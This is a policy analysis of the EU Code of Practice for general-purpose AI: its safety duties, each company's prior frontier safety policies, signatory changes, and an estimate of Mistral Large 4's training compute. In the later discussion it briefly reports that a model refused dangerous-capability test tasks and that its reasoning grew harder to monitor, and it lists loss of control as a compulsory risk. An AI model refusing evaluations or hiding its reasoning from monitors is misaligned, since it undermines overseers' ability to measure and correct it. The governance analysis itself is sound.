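# Did the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI matter most for companies without mature safety frameworks?

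## What the Code requires, and where the signatories stood when they signed

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary set of commitments that the European Commission published on 10 July 2025 to help AI companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Some signatories, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (the leading labs), already had detailed public policies on severe risks from their models. Others, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Mistral and Aleph Alpha (the later adopters), had recent or thin policies, or none. Did the Code change the later adopters more than it changed the leading labs?

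### Two tiers of duties

Most of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals with particular uses of AI, such as hiring or policing, but one chapter deals with the general-purpose models that such uses can be built on. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes the Code as key to putting the Act into practice and notes the heated discussions around it.

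A general-purpose AI model is one that shows significant generality and can do many distinct tasks competently, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025). The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the obvious cases. The Commission's guidelines add a rougher working test: more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute and the ability to generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). (A FLOP is one floating-point operation, and the total over a training run measures how much computing went into the model.)

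Article 53 of the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to keep technical documentation, pass information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of systemic-risk models, meaning models at the frontier of capability that could cause large-scale harm, have further duties under Article 55. They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

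The Code follows the same division. Its transparency and copyright chapters address the obligations in Article 53, and its Safety and Security chapter (the safety chapter) addresses those in Article 55, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

Signing the Code does not change a company's legal duties. The European Commission says in its questions and answers on the Code that it creates no obligations beyond the Act. Signing does make it easier to show compliance, because the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, focuses on whether signatories follow the Code. In a separate FAQ on signing, the Commission tells companies that don't sign to show compliance in other ways, such as a gap analysis comparing their own measures with the Code's. It also warns them to expect more requests for information and for access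 to their models.

A provider may opt out of a chapter, but it then loses the benefit of signing for that chapter. It may also sign the safety chapter without having or planning a model with systemic risk, in which case the AI Office expects it to name the models it will apply the chapter to. A signatory may withdraw at any time.

The Code's effect is somewhat hard to measure because the AI Act imposes the underlying duties. Meta refused to sign the Code, yet it has the same Article 55 duties as a signatory for any systemic-risk model it places on the EU market. When a signatory writes a new risk document, the Act is the source of the obligation, and the Code specifies what goes into the document, when it is due and who gets to read it.

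### The ten commitments

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the Code, with over 1,400 participants by the Commission's count. For the safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*, set out ten commitments. Signatories promise to:

1. adopt a Safety and Security Framework, a document on how the company manages systemic risk, and keep it up to date;
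2. identify the systemic risks of each model and write scenarios of how each risk could materialise;
3. analyse each risk through model evaluations, risk modelling, estimates of probability and severity, and monitoring after release;
4. decide whether the risks are acceptable, and proceed only if they are;
5. apply safety mitigations that hold up against deliberate attempts to break them;
6. secure the model against theft and unauthorised release;
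7. give the AI Office a Model Report on each model;
8. allocate responsibility for systemic risk, with the resources to go with it;
9. track serious incidents and report them, with a first report due within two to 15 days depending on the harm;
10. keep further documentation for the AI Office and publish summaries where necessary.

The Framework is the easiest of these to compare with what companies had before, because it resembles a frontier safety policy, a document in which a company explains how it evaluates and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Measure 1.1 requires the signatory to define measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier above what the model has reached, and to say what mitigations each tier calls for. The signatory must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached,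 and disclose whether outsiders such as governments have any influence on its decisions to proceed. At least once a year from the model's release, it must check whether the Framework is still adequate and whether the signatory has followed it, and record any lapses.

Companies identify some risks for themselves, working from broad headings such as public health and fundamental rights. Four risks are compulsory for every provider to which the chapter applies:

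- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where the worry is that a model lowers the barrier for attackers or increases the damage they can do;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning help with large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or high-stakes decision-makers believe or do.

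A signatory must set tiers for these four risks. For other risks, it may use different acceptance criteria if tiers are not suitable. A company that has never written about loss of control must therefore do so once the chapter applies to it.

The Model Report covers one model, or several whose assessments depend on one another. The signatory must describe the model, including its system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before any user input), justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. The report must also include evaluation results, any reports from outside evaluators, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can examine raw behaviour as well as scores. Signatories must update the reports for their most capable models at least every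 six months, with a few exceptions.

Commitment 8 covers who in the company is responsible for systemic risk. Measure 8.1 divides that responsibility into four roles: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that this management works. A signatory is presumed to comply if it gives oversight to a board committee or an independent body, ownership to executives who run research or product, monitoring to an executive who runs neither, and assurance to someone like a head of internal audit. A large company with a compliance department can probably fill these roles by renaming some existing posts. This is a bigger change for a smaller firm, so the Code lets small and medium-sized companies give oversight to a single board member and put less detail in their Model Reports.

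Companies behind the frontier also get some relief, whatever their size. A model is exempt from all of Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing it.

### Who receives the documents, and when

A signatory must confirm its Framework, meaning that its own governance approves it, no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission of a systemic-risk model and also no later than two weeks before placing that model on the market. Signing does not trigger either deadline, so a company that builds no systemic-risk model can remain a signatory indefinitely without having to produce a Framework.

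Measure 1.4 requires a signatory to give the AI Office unredacted access to its Framework within five business days of the Framework's confirmation. The signatory must also submit its Model Report by the time the model reaches the market. It can take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it provides an interim report without delay. The Act's confidentiality rules cover what the AI Office receives.

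The public has a much weaker claim to see the signatories' Frameworks and Model Reports. Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries of them only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and allows them to remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine their safeguards. The measure does not specify who judges what is necessary, so the company itself makes the initial decision.

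Even that conditional duty does not apply to a "similarly safe or safer" model. To claim this status, a signatory compares its model with a reference model that either was on the market before the chapter appeared or has since gone through the full risk assessment. The signatory must have good inside knowledge of the reference model and must foresee no materially different route to harm from the new one. The new model must also score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or immaterial differences. If all of a company's models qualify, it need not publish a summary of its Framework. A company behind the frontier is more likely to be in that position than one that keeps releasing the world's most capable model, though the requirement of inside knowledge limits which reference models it can use.

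The text of the Code therefore allows a later adopter to send the AI Office a complete Framework and publish nothing. Outsiders can't distinguish such a company from one that sent nothing, so counting published documents gives only a minimum for what the Code has brought about. The count probably understates the Code's effect most for later adopters, since the leading labs were in the habit of publishing anyway.

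### The dates

The drafters released a first draft in November 2024, a second in December 2024 and a third in March 2025. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 16 commitments that applied only to providers of systemic-risk models, compared with ten in the final safety chapter. A company writing its first frontier safety policy in early 2025 could already read two drafts, so any before-and-after comparison should allow for the possibility that the Code influenced policies written before July 2025.

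The Act's duties for new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, three weeks after the Code's final text was published. The Commission promised that for the first year, if a signatory did not carry out every commitment at once, the AI Office would treat it as acting in good faith and work with it. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among these powers, and the Commission can also impose fines.

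Under the EU AI Act's *Article 111*, providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. EU legislators amended the article in 2026 but kept this date. The 2027 deadline covers OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The drafting chairs gave these as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market in July 2025, in a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the text. Only systemic-risk models released from 2 August 2025 onward had to have a Framework and a Model Report at release, and the Commission's power to fine providers that lack them is only about two months old.

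### What each company had published by July 2025

Before the Code existed, 16 companies had each promised to publish a framework for evaluating and managing severe risks. They did so in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments), agreed at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK government listed Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and Mistral among the 16, alongside Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Four more companies joined later.

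METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, tracks which companies have published frontier safety policies. The March 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) names twelve, including Amazon and Microsoft. It also shows which of nine elements each policy contains, such as capability thresholds, security for the model's parameters and conditions for halting deployment. The last column of the table below gives the number of elements in each company's policy.

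| Company | Seoul commitments | Frontier safety policy by July 2025 | Elements, of nine, in METR's March 2025 table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Responsible Scaling Policy | 9 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Preparedness Framework | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Frontier Safety Framework | 9 |
| Microsoft | Yes | Frontier Governance Framework | 9 |
| Amazon | Yes | Frontier Model Safety Framework | 8 |
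| IBM | Yes | None; a summary of existing governance | – |
| Mistral | Yes | None | – |
| Aleph Alpha | No | None known | – |

The later adopters clearly started from different positions. Microsoft's policy had every element METR looked for, and Amazon's lacked only conditions for halting development. On this measure, both companies were close to the leading labs four months before the Code came out, and differed from them in that their policies were new. The measure is generous because METR recorded whether each element was present, not how much it committed the company to.

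METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running web list, includes the French developer Mistral among the companies that had agreed to the Seoul commitments but not yet published a framework. Mistral is listed this way in copies from both early 2025 and December 2025. Unless it published a policy and took it down again between those dates, it had none in July.

Whether IBM had published a safety framework is more debatable. In *Trustworthy AI at scale*, a February 2025 post, IBM presented its governance as its answer to the Seoul commitments. It described ethics principles, an internal governance programme and a responsible use guide for its Granite models, with steps for preparing data, training, screening for vulnerabilities and gathering feedback. But it named no capability level in the post at which it would add safeguards or hold back a release. In a footnote to the March 2025 document,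 METR counts IBM among companies that had published "similar documents", but on its web list it says that IBM summarised existing practices without publishing a framework for severe risks. The web list's description fits the post better.

METR's lists cover the companies that made the Seoul commitments, and the December web list accounts for all 20 of them. Aleph Alpha, a German company, is not one of the 20, so its absence from the list of published policies is little evidence that it had no policy. Aleph Alpha's *A Signature and a Stance* explains why the company signed the Code and offers its model cards, source-available code and detailed documentation as proof of good practice. It praises the Code for transparency toward customers and for obligations that scale with a provider's size, but it mentions no policy on severe risks. That is weak evidence that Aleph Alpha had no such policy,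 though a company with one would have had good reason to mention it there.

It is also unclear whether Aleph Alpha's signature covers the safety chapter. MLex's *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models* mentions that the company would endorse transparency and copyright. However, the Commission lists Aleph Alpha without restriction, while it lists xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as having signed only the safety chapter.

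*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) graded the documents of twelve developers. It found that a company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. The grading came after the Code, and low marks for vague commitments suggest that even companies with a long-standing policy still had much to write.

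The Code's four compulsory risks required something new of the leading labs as well. Of the five companies in the table that had a policy, only OpenAI had one that covered persuasion or manipulation in METR's March 2025 survey, and METR's December 2025 edition no longer listed persuasion for OpenAI. The March entry for Anthropic included neither manipulation nor cyber offence. IBM, Mistral and Aleph Alpha had further to go, if the safety chapter applied to them, because they had no public policy to extend.

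METR's December edition lists the same twelve companies with frontier safety policies as the March edition, so no company had been added five months after the Code came out. Given the wording of Measure 10.2, this cannot settle whether the Code influenced any company, but it does rule out a quick wave of first-time public policies.

### Who is still on the list

The Commission announced the first signatories on 1 August 2025. There were about 26, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025), and they included all five later adopters. By April 2026 the Commission's list had 28 names, plus xAI in a separate note. A copy of the list from September 2026 has 21, again plus xAI.

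Eight names disappeared from the list: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. AI Studio Delta was added. The drop is less dramatic than it looks, because none of the eight had made the Seoul commitments or appears among METR's published policies, and Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Mistral, Aleph Alpha, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all remained. The European Commission already showed the newer list on 1 August 2026, the day before its enforcement powers began. Some companies may have left to avoid fines, but the Commission gives no reason on the page and may have removed some names itself.

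## Three answers to the question, and the argument for each

All eight companies stayed on the list, but a signature doesn't show what a company did differently afterwards. The Code may have changed the later adopters most, the leading labs most, or nobody very much. There is a serious argument for each view, and the arguments rest partly on different ideas of what counts as a change.

### The case for later adopters

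If every company has to reach the same standard, the company furthest below it has the most to do. The argument that the Code therefore mattered most for later adopters is reconstructed here from parts that several authors supply. Siméon Campos, founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, came close to stating it in *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025), a talk he gave a few weeks after the Code came out. He hoped the Code would raise the floor for companies "that are really not doing much", although another effect excited him more.

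The AI Act also introduced legal penalties. By July 2025 Mistral still hadn't published the framework it had promised at Seoul, and it faced no penalty under the commitments. Under the AI Act, a breach can cost a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Henry Papadatos, *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, AI Frontiers, 2025). Campos found in conversations with company representatives that they gave the Code far higher priority than the Seoul commitments. This is one person's impression of companies he didn't name, but it is what one would expect if fines matter.

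Papadatos also wrote that companies following the Code gain a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume they comply with the Act, but this overstates the legal effect of signing. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that Article 55(2) lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, but the presumption comes only with harmonised standards published in the EU's Official Journal. The Code's objectives, in the Future of Life Institute's web edition, also warn that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. If anything, this strengthens the case that the Code mattered most for later adopters, because a company can't settle the question of compliance just by signing and filing a thin document.

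Catching up has also become easy, at least in writing. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) sets out a framework for an imaginary developer, drawing mainly on the safety chapter. METR placed it in the public domain and offers it as an editable file. The August 2025 edition gives a company definitions of the four compulsory risks, a procedure for selecting others, a list of public benchmarks to run, deadlines for incident reports and the required contents of a Model Report.

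The company also gets several measurable risk tiers. A model reaches the example tier for cyber offence if it can solve half of the hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The company promises that before developing such a model, it will have security that would stop most malicious attackers from stealing the model's parameters. It also promises that before releasing the model, it will check the identity of users who want the advanced cyber capabilities, monitor for misuse, and train the model to refuse harmful requests.

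For biological and chemical weapons, a later adopter can rely on the judgement of the leading labs. As a precaution, the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had each treated their model as possibly able to help non-experts make such weapons. Under METR's wording, a company presumes that any model with biological benchmark scores similar to those models' scores has reached the tier, unless later evidence indicates otherwise. A company that adopts this wording needs to run the benchmarks and compare the results, but it doesn't need to work out for itself where the danger begins.

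METR left some parts blank. Under harmful manipulation, it quotes the Code's definition and follows the words "Risk tier" with an ellipsis. The company must also supply its own forecasts of when it will pass its highest current tier, its security measures for each tier and its reasons for testing at particular points in training. Most of these depend on facts that only the company has, but the manipulation tier is probably missing because there was little agreement on what a dangerous level of persuasion would look like.

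A company that filled in every blank in the example would still have more work to do. Commitment 1 requires a state-of-the-art Framework, which the Code defines as one at the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. In the November 2025 edition, METR states that it does not believe the example is state-of-the-art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. Developers further back can start with METR's even simpler *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, which begins with preliminary, low-cost evaluations and has placeholder details for the company to replace.

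An organisation is the hardest thing to copy. METR's example covers risk responsibility with job titles in square brackets, and the company has to find the people. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this part of the Code, Commitment 8, and includes a detailed checklist for allocating four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A company starting from nothing would have to create all four and give each of them staff, money, computing power and access to information. An auditor with no access to evaluation results, for example, could confirm only that the paperwork exists. The Commission also discusses the duty to promote a healthy risk culture, but it concentrates on allocating responsibilities, where the need for clarification is greatest. It published the report on 28 October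 2026, almost 15 months after the Act's duties began, so companies building these functions from scratch had to start without it.

Campos considered risk responsibility, covered by Commitment 8, the biggest change from the industry's existing practice. He compared it with the "three lines of defence" used in other industries, which separate the people who take risks from those who monitor them and those who audit the monitoring. He thought OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was unusual in already covering much of this. Commitment 8 therefore required major changes at some leading labs too, and it supports the view that the Code mattered most for later adopters only if they had less of this structure in place than the leading labs did.

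### The case for the leading labs

Campos was more excited about the Code's effect on the companies with the best safety practices. He expected the worst companies to do the minimum they could get away with, and he thought the EU alone would struggle to make them do more. But even the best companies had obvious gaps. Each had picked its own set of risks and practices, and none was ahead on every count. If the Code led one company to develop a better method, others could adopt it later even if EU enforcement weakened.

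He gave two examples of practices that were rare even among the leaders. Companies seldom published the scenarios that worried them (he made an exception for Meta), which made it hard for outsiders to judge their thresholds. They also didn't publish estimates of how likely a given harm was. An estimate could be rough, such as a 1% to 10% chance that someone misuses a company's model to kill more than a thousand people. Papadatos, in AI Frontiers, likewise saw risk modelling and estimation as a major advance, because companies typically compared test results with a capability threshold without estimating the harm that would follow.

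By this argument, companies with mature policies still had to do most of the new work. However, Campos suspected that some labs already made such estimates but kept them private for fear of bad publicity. For those labs, the Code mainly changed who sees the estimates.

The recurring duties, such as the six-monthly updates to Model Reports, also fall more heavily on companies with the most capable models. Campos gave the example of a company that releases Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, Anthropic's large, medium and small models, at the same time. Once the company has shown that Opus is safe and applied similar safeguards to the other two, it has little left to do specifically for them. A company behind the frontier may be able to claim "similarly safe or safer" status even for its flagship. Under METR's example framework, a model with that status for a given risk needs no independent external evaluation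 of that risk.

Some later adopters may owe nothing under the safety chapter at all. The drafters intended it to apply to between five and 15 providers at a time, according to Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*. That is fewer than the number of signatories. A regulator with a limited staff also has good reason to direct its questions to the companies with the most dangerous models. (The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.)

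The stakes are another reason, though this part of the argument is a reconstruction. A small improvement in how OpenAI tests a model that can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks may prevent more harm than a complete overhaul at a company whose model adds little to what anyone can already download. If the Code matters to the extent that it reduces risk, it could matter most for the leading labs even if they changed less.

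This case has two weak points. First, Campos's remark about the worst players doesn't obviously describe the later adopters. He named xAI as a company that leaves safety to the last minute, if it addresses it at all, and he expected Meta to look for ways around the rules. Microsoft and Amazon have compliance departments and much other business in Europe, so they have less reason to resist the rules. Second, more contact with a regulator doesn't necessarily lead to more change. A lab that already publishes a long report with every model may be able to satisfy much of the Code by rearranging its existing material and adding some sections.

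### The case that little changed

A sceptic could accept that companies filed many new documents and still argue that the Code changed little, on the grounds that it wrote down what leading labs already did and left companies to decide for themselves what counts as safe. This argument, too, is partly a reconstruction.

There is good evidence for the first claim. Soder and Prović describe the Code as formalising norms that had already emerged, with a Safety and Security Framework that mirrors the policies of developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Prović works at the AI Office, which gives their view of the drafters' intentions some weight but also means she is not a neutral observer. METR found in March 2025 that nine of the twelve existing policies, including Amazon's and Microsoft's, had capability thresholds, and that eleven covered security for the model's parameters. Existing company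 practices overlapped enough with the chapter's measures for Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) to compare the two in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*.

Soder and Prović argue, however, that the Code adds specificity, timelines and legal weight to promises that companies had made in general terms, so they don't conclude that it was redundant. The claim about existing practice also can't cover Mistral and IBM, so the sceptic has to argue either that the safety chapter didn't apply to them or that they could comply without doing much.

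The drafters also removed some demands that would have been new. The changelog of METR's August 2025 example lists differences between the third draft and the final text. The final text no longer required companies to define their risk acceptance criteria in advance, dropped red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and required less public transparency. The drafters kept protection for whistleblowers until the last draft and then removed it, which Campos guessed was due to pressure from a large company. METR also lists new requirements, such as giving outside evaluators the most capable version of the model.

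Papadatos supported the Code, but he conceded in AI Frontiers that companies still decide how to categorise risk and how much of it to accept. He contrasted this with American aviation rules, which require catastrophic failures to be rarer than one per billion flight hours. No regulator has set a comparable number for AI. He also doubted that fines would deter companies that already spend far more than they earn. That may be true of some leading labs, but Amazon and Microsoft are profitable, and any fine would be based on the whole company's turnover.

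Maria Federica Martino Lena takes the point about discretion furthest in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, a 2026 Tech Policy Press article. Martino Lena writes that the Code names the steps at which a company must disclose information, but lets companies decide what is relevant and how to describe it. A provider can therefore meet the requirements while disclosing little.

One of Martino Lena's examples is GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI released in September 2026. Astra sometimes refused to carry out a task meant to test its dangerous capabilities. A refusal could mean that the model couldn't do the task or that it could but wouldn't. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which treats the model as capable whenever it declines. The choice was cautious and OpenAI disclosed it, but Martino Lena objects that it reads as a technical detail when it is a judgement about which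 error is worse. OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and released the model anyway, relying mainly on its underlying alignment. She thinks more testing wouldn't settle such decisions, because someone still has to decide what counts as harmful or as a good evaluation.

She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the steps that require such judgements, and that companies identify the step to which each of their decisions belongs. She doesn't argue that the Code changed nothing. Her examples all come from leading labs, and they show only that an informed reader can find these judgements when a company publishes a lot.

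The best reply is that companies now have to justify their criteria to a regulator with enforcement powers. Martino Lena acknowledges that the safety chapter requires companies to justify the criteria attached to risk tiers, though she objects that they decide how much to justify. Before the AI Act, a company that set a lax threshold faced criticism at worst.

The AI Office can also narrow the discretion over time. In July 2026 it discussed "marginal risk" clauses with a taskforce of signatories. These clauses let a company count only the risk that its model adds to what is already available, so a rival's careless release can give the company a reason to relax its own safeguards. The AI Office took the position that companies may use the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence, according to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, a German trade-press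 article. A company that relied on such a clause would have lost some freedom even though the Code's text had not changed. Whether the company then behaves differently depends on whether the AI Office follows up.

### Four kinds of change

People who disagree about the Code's effect are often talking about different effects. At least four are worth keeping apart:

- a document exists that didn't exist before;
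- the content of the document meets the Code;
- the company behaves differently;
- the risk from its models falls.

A company can produce a framework with METR's example and a few decisions about wording. Meeting the Code's requirements for its content is harder. A framework that still had no tier for harmful manipulation would fall short.

Voluntary promises have tended to fail when companies had to act on them. After several AI companies made safety commitments to the White House in 2023, they set up email addresses for reporting vulnerabilities. Campos recalled that someone later tested the addresses and found that some companies replied, but almost none fixed the problems. He was speaking from memory, so the details may be off. A company could treat a Framework the same way by naming an executive as risk owner, giving her no staff and releasing the next model on the original date.

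Evidence of changed conduct would include a company running an evaluation it had previously skipped, delaying a release, or giving its auditors real access. Outsiders can also check, as Campos suggested, whether companies release models before publishing their system cards, which report safety tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 well before publishing its system card, and OpenAI made o3 available in its Deep Research tool before publishing a card for o3. Campos expected this to happen less often if the AI Office enforced the Code. The check only works for companies that publish system cards.

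It is even harder to show that risk fell. A company might test a model thoroughly, find nothing alarming and release it unchanged. The test was worth doing, but it didn't make the model safer. Even when a safeguard does prevent harm, nobody observes the attack that didn't happen. Papadatos also points out in AI Frontiers that the Code doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally, which he considers a significant source of loss-of-control risk. A company could therefore comply fully with the Code and still run serious risks with its internal models.

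The Code could have led to most of the new documents at later adopters and most of the risk reduction at leading labs, in which case the two views would each be right about a different effect. Evidence that companies wrote new documents also doesn't refute the sceptic's claim that their conduct stayed the same.

### Where the answers part

The disagreements that remain depend largely on four matters of fact.

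The first step is to establish which companies the safety chapter covers, because it can have little direct effect on a company that has no systemic-risk model. If IBM and Aleph Alpha have none, the comparison loses two of the companies that had the most left to write in their safety policies. The argument that the Code mattered most for later adopters would then depend on Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral, and two of those three already had fairly complete policies.

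The size of the gap depends on the measure. By METR's count of elements, Microsoft had no gap in March 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* used a more demanding scale, which gave credit for an executive risk officer with sufficient resources, an internal audit function, a board committee on risk and a strong risk culture. Most companies scored low on it. Later adopters changed most only if their gap was larger than the gap at the leading labs and they closed more of it.

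Campos's prediction was about observed change. He expected visible effects by the middle of 2026, and roughly guessed that companies would have to be fulfilling about three quarters of the commitments by then. The comparison needs care because leading labs often revise their policies. A new version of Anthropic's policy is evidence of the Code's influence only if it contains something that Anthropic would otherwise have left out. The change is easier to notice when a company that had no policy publishes its first one.

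The cause of any change is the hardest to establish. METR's November 2025 example draws on both the Code and California's SB 53, a frontier AI transparency law, and labels passages by source. A company that adopted the whole example would produce one document for two laws. METR based an earlier edition, published in April 2025, on the Code's third draft, so some of the Code's influence may predate July. The most informative changes are therefore those that the Code requires and that companies had little other reason to make. Few policies covered harmful manipulation before July 2025, and METR's example offered no threshold to copy, so a company that has since defined a measurable tier for it was probably responding to the Code.

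## Which signatories the safety chapter binds

Only a company with a systemic-risk model has to write a Framework or define a tier for harmful manipulation. Among the later adopters, Mistral probably came under the safety chapter in October 2026, when it released Mistral Large 4. IBM and Aleph Alpha probably haven't come under it, and it's less clear whether Amazon and Microsoft have.

### How a model gets the label

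Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model counts as a systemic-risk model if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models have shown, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general-purpose AI obligations*. That is hard to measure, so the Act presumes that a model has them once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold, based on criteria such as parameter count, dataset size, training compute and the kinds of input and output the model handles. A company that stays just under 10^25 FLOP may therefore still fall under the safety chapter.

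Training compute is a crude measure of how dangerous a model is. The European Commission calls it an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission still uses it because it combines the size of the model with the amount of training data, and because providers can estimate it fairly easily. The Commission makes this argument for the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which marks out general-purpose models, but it applies equally to the higher one. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the interpretation in the guidelines.

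The threshold applies to cumulative compute, which under Recital 111 of the Act includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Technology's Legal Edge notes that if a company distils a model (trains a small one to imitate it) or quantises it (stores its parameters with less precision), the compute used for the original still counts.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The notification includes the compute estimate and the method used to produce it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The duty can arise before training starts. Large training runs need chips reserved well in advance, so the Commission expects providers to anticipate meeting the threshold, as PPC Land reports in *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new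 regulatory guidelines*. Signatories must also confirm their Framework within four weeks of the notification.

Under Article 52, a provider can contest the systemic-risk label by arguing in its notification that the model's specific characteristics mean it exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the label stands. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can request a reassessment no earlier than six months after the decision.

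Companies behind the frontier probably have the best grounds for contesting their classification. The threshold is fixed at 10^25 FLOP, while the definition of high-impact capabilities moves with the most advanced models. As the leading labs train on more compute, a model slightly above the threshold may fall well short of the capabilities it is supposed to indicate. However, the provider has to make that case, and the Commission decides.

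### Estimating the compute behind Mistral Large 4

The usual estimate of training compute is:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word), and D is the number of tokens in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more operations.

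Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters to process each token. For these models, N is the number of active parameters. Mistral reports that Large 4 has 1 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. Each training token therefore takes about 6 × 49 billion, or 2.94 × 10^11, FLOP, so training would reach 10^25 FLOP at about 34 trillion tokens.

Mistral's launch post doesn't give a token count, so it doesn't show whether the company trained on that many tokens. The number of active parameters is also slightly uncertain, since news.at's *Mistral Large 4* cites a figure of about 52 billion from the model card. That figure would lower the crossing point to 32 trillion tokens, which makes little difference.

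The hardware provides a second estimate of the training compute. Mistral trained the model from scratch on 3,800 NVIDIA Grace Blackwell GPUs. If each GPU performed 10^15 useful operations per second, the cluster would perform 3.8 × 10^18 per second and pass a total of 10^25 after about 30 days. The rate per GPU has to be assumed, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other and never reach their advertised speed.

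Training took two months, according to Clubic's *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra* and StartupCafe's *Startup-ul francez Mistral lansează un nou model de inteligenţă artificială*, which relays CNBC's reporting. Both round the number of chips to 4,000, and their figures probably come from Mistral, so they are not independent confirmations. Sixty days at the assumed rate comes to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the threshold.

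Over 60 days, the model would stay below the threshold only if each chip averaged less than about 5 × 10^14 useful operations per second, half the assumed rate. This could have happened. At the full assumed rate, the cluster would have processed about 67 trillion tokens, which is so much data that the real rate may well have been lower.

Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and gets rewarded for good results, further complicates the estimate. The model spends much of this stage generating attempts, which takes about two operations per active parameter per token, and chips often run this generation less efficiently than ordinary training. Mistral relied heavily on reinforcement learning. The company built a system that can generate hundreds of thousands of isolated practice environments for the model, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa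 recette magique*.

However, training continued after the first two months. Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that Mistral opened a preview on 6 October 2026 and continued with three weeks of reinforcement learning before releasing the parameters. If the whole cluster ran throughout those three weeks, the average rate needed to cross the threshold falls to about 3.8 × 10^14 operations per second.

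Large 4 is therefore probably above 10^25 FLOP, but this is an estimate. According to news.at, Mistral's documents don't include the model's classification under the AI Act. Mistral lists the model's predecessor, Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, as a "General Purpose AI Model", with no mention of systemic risk. Every systemic-risk model is also a general-purpose model, so the label doesn't quite rule out that Large 3 is one, though a company filling in a "Classification" column would presumably use the more specific term.

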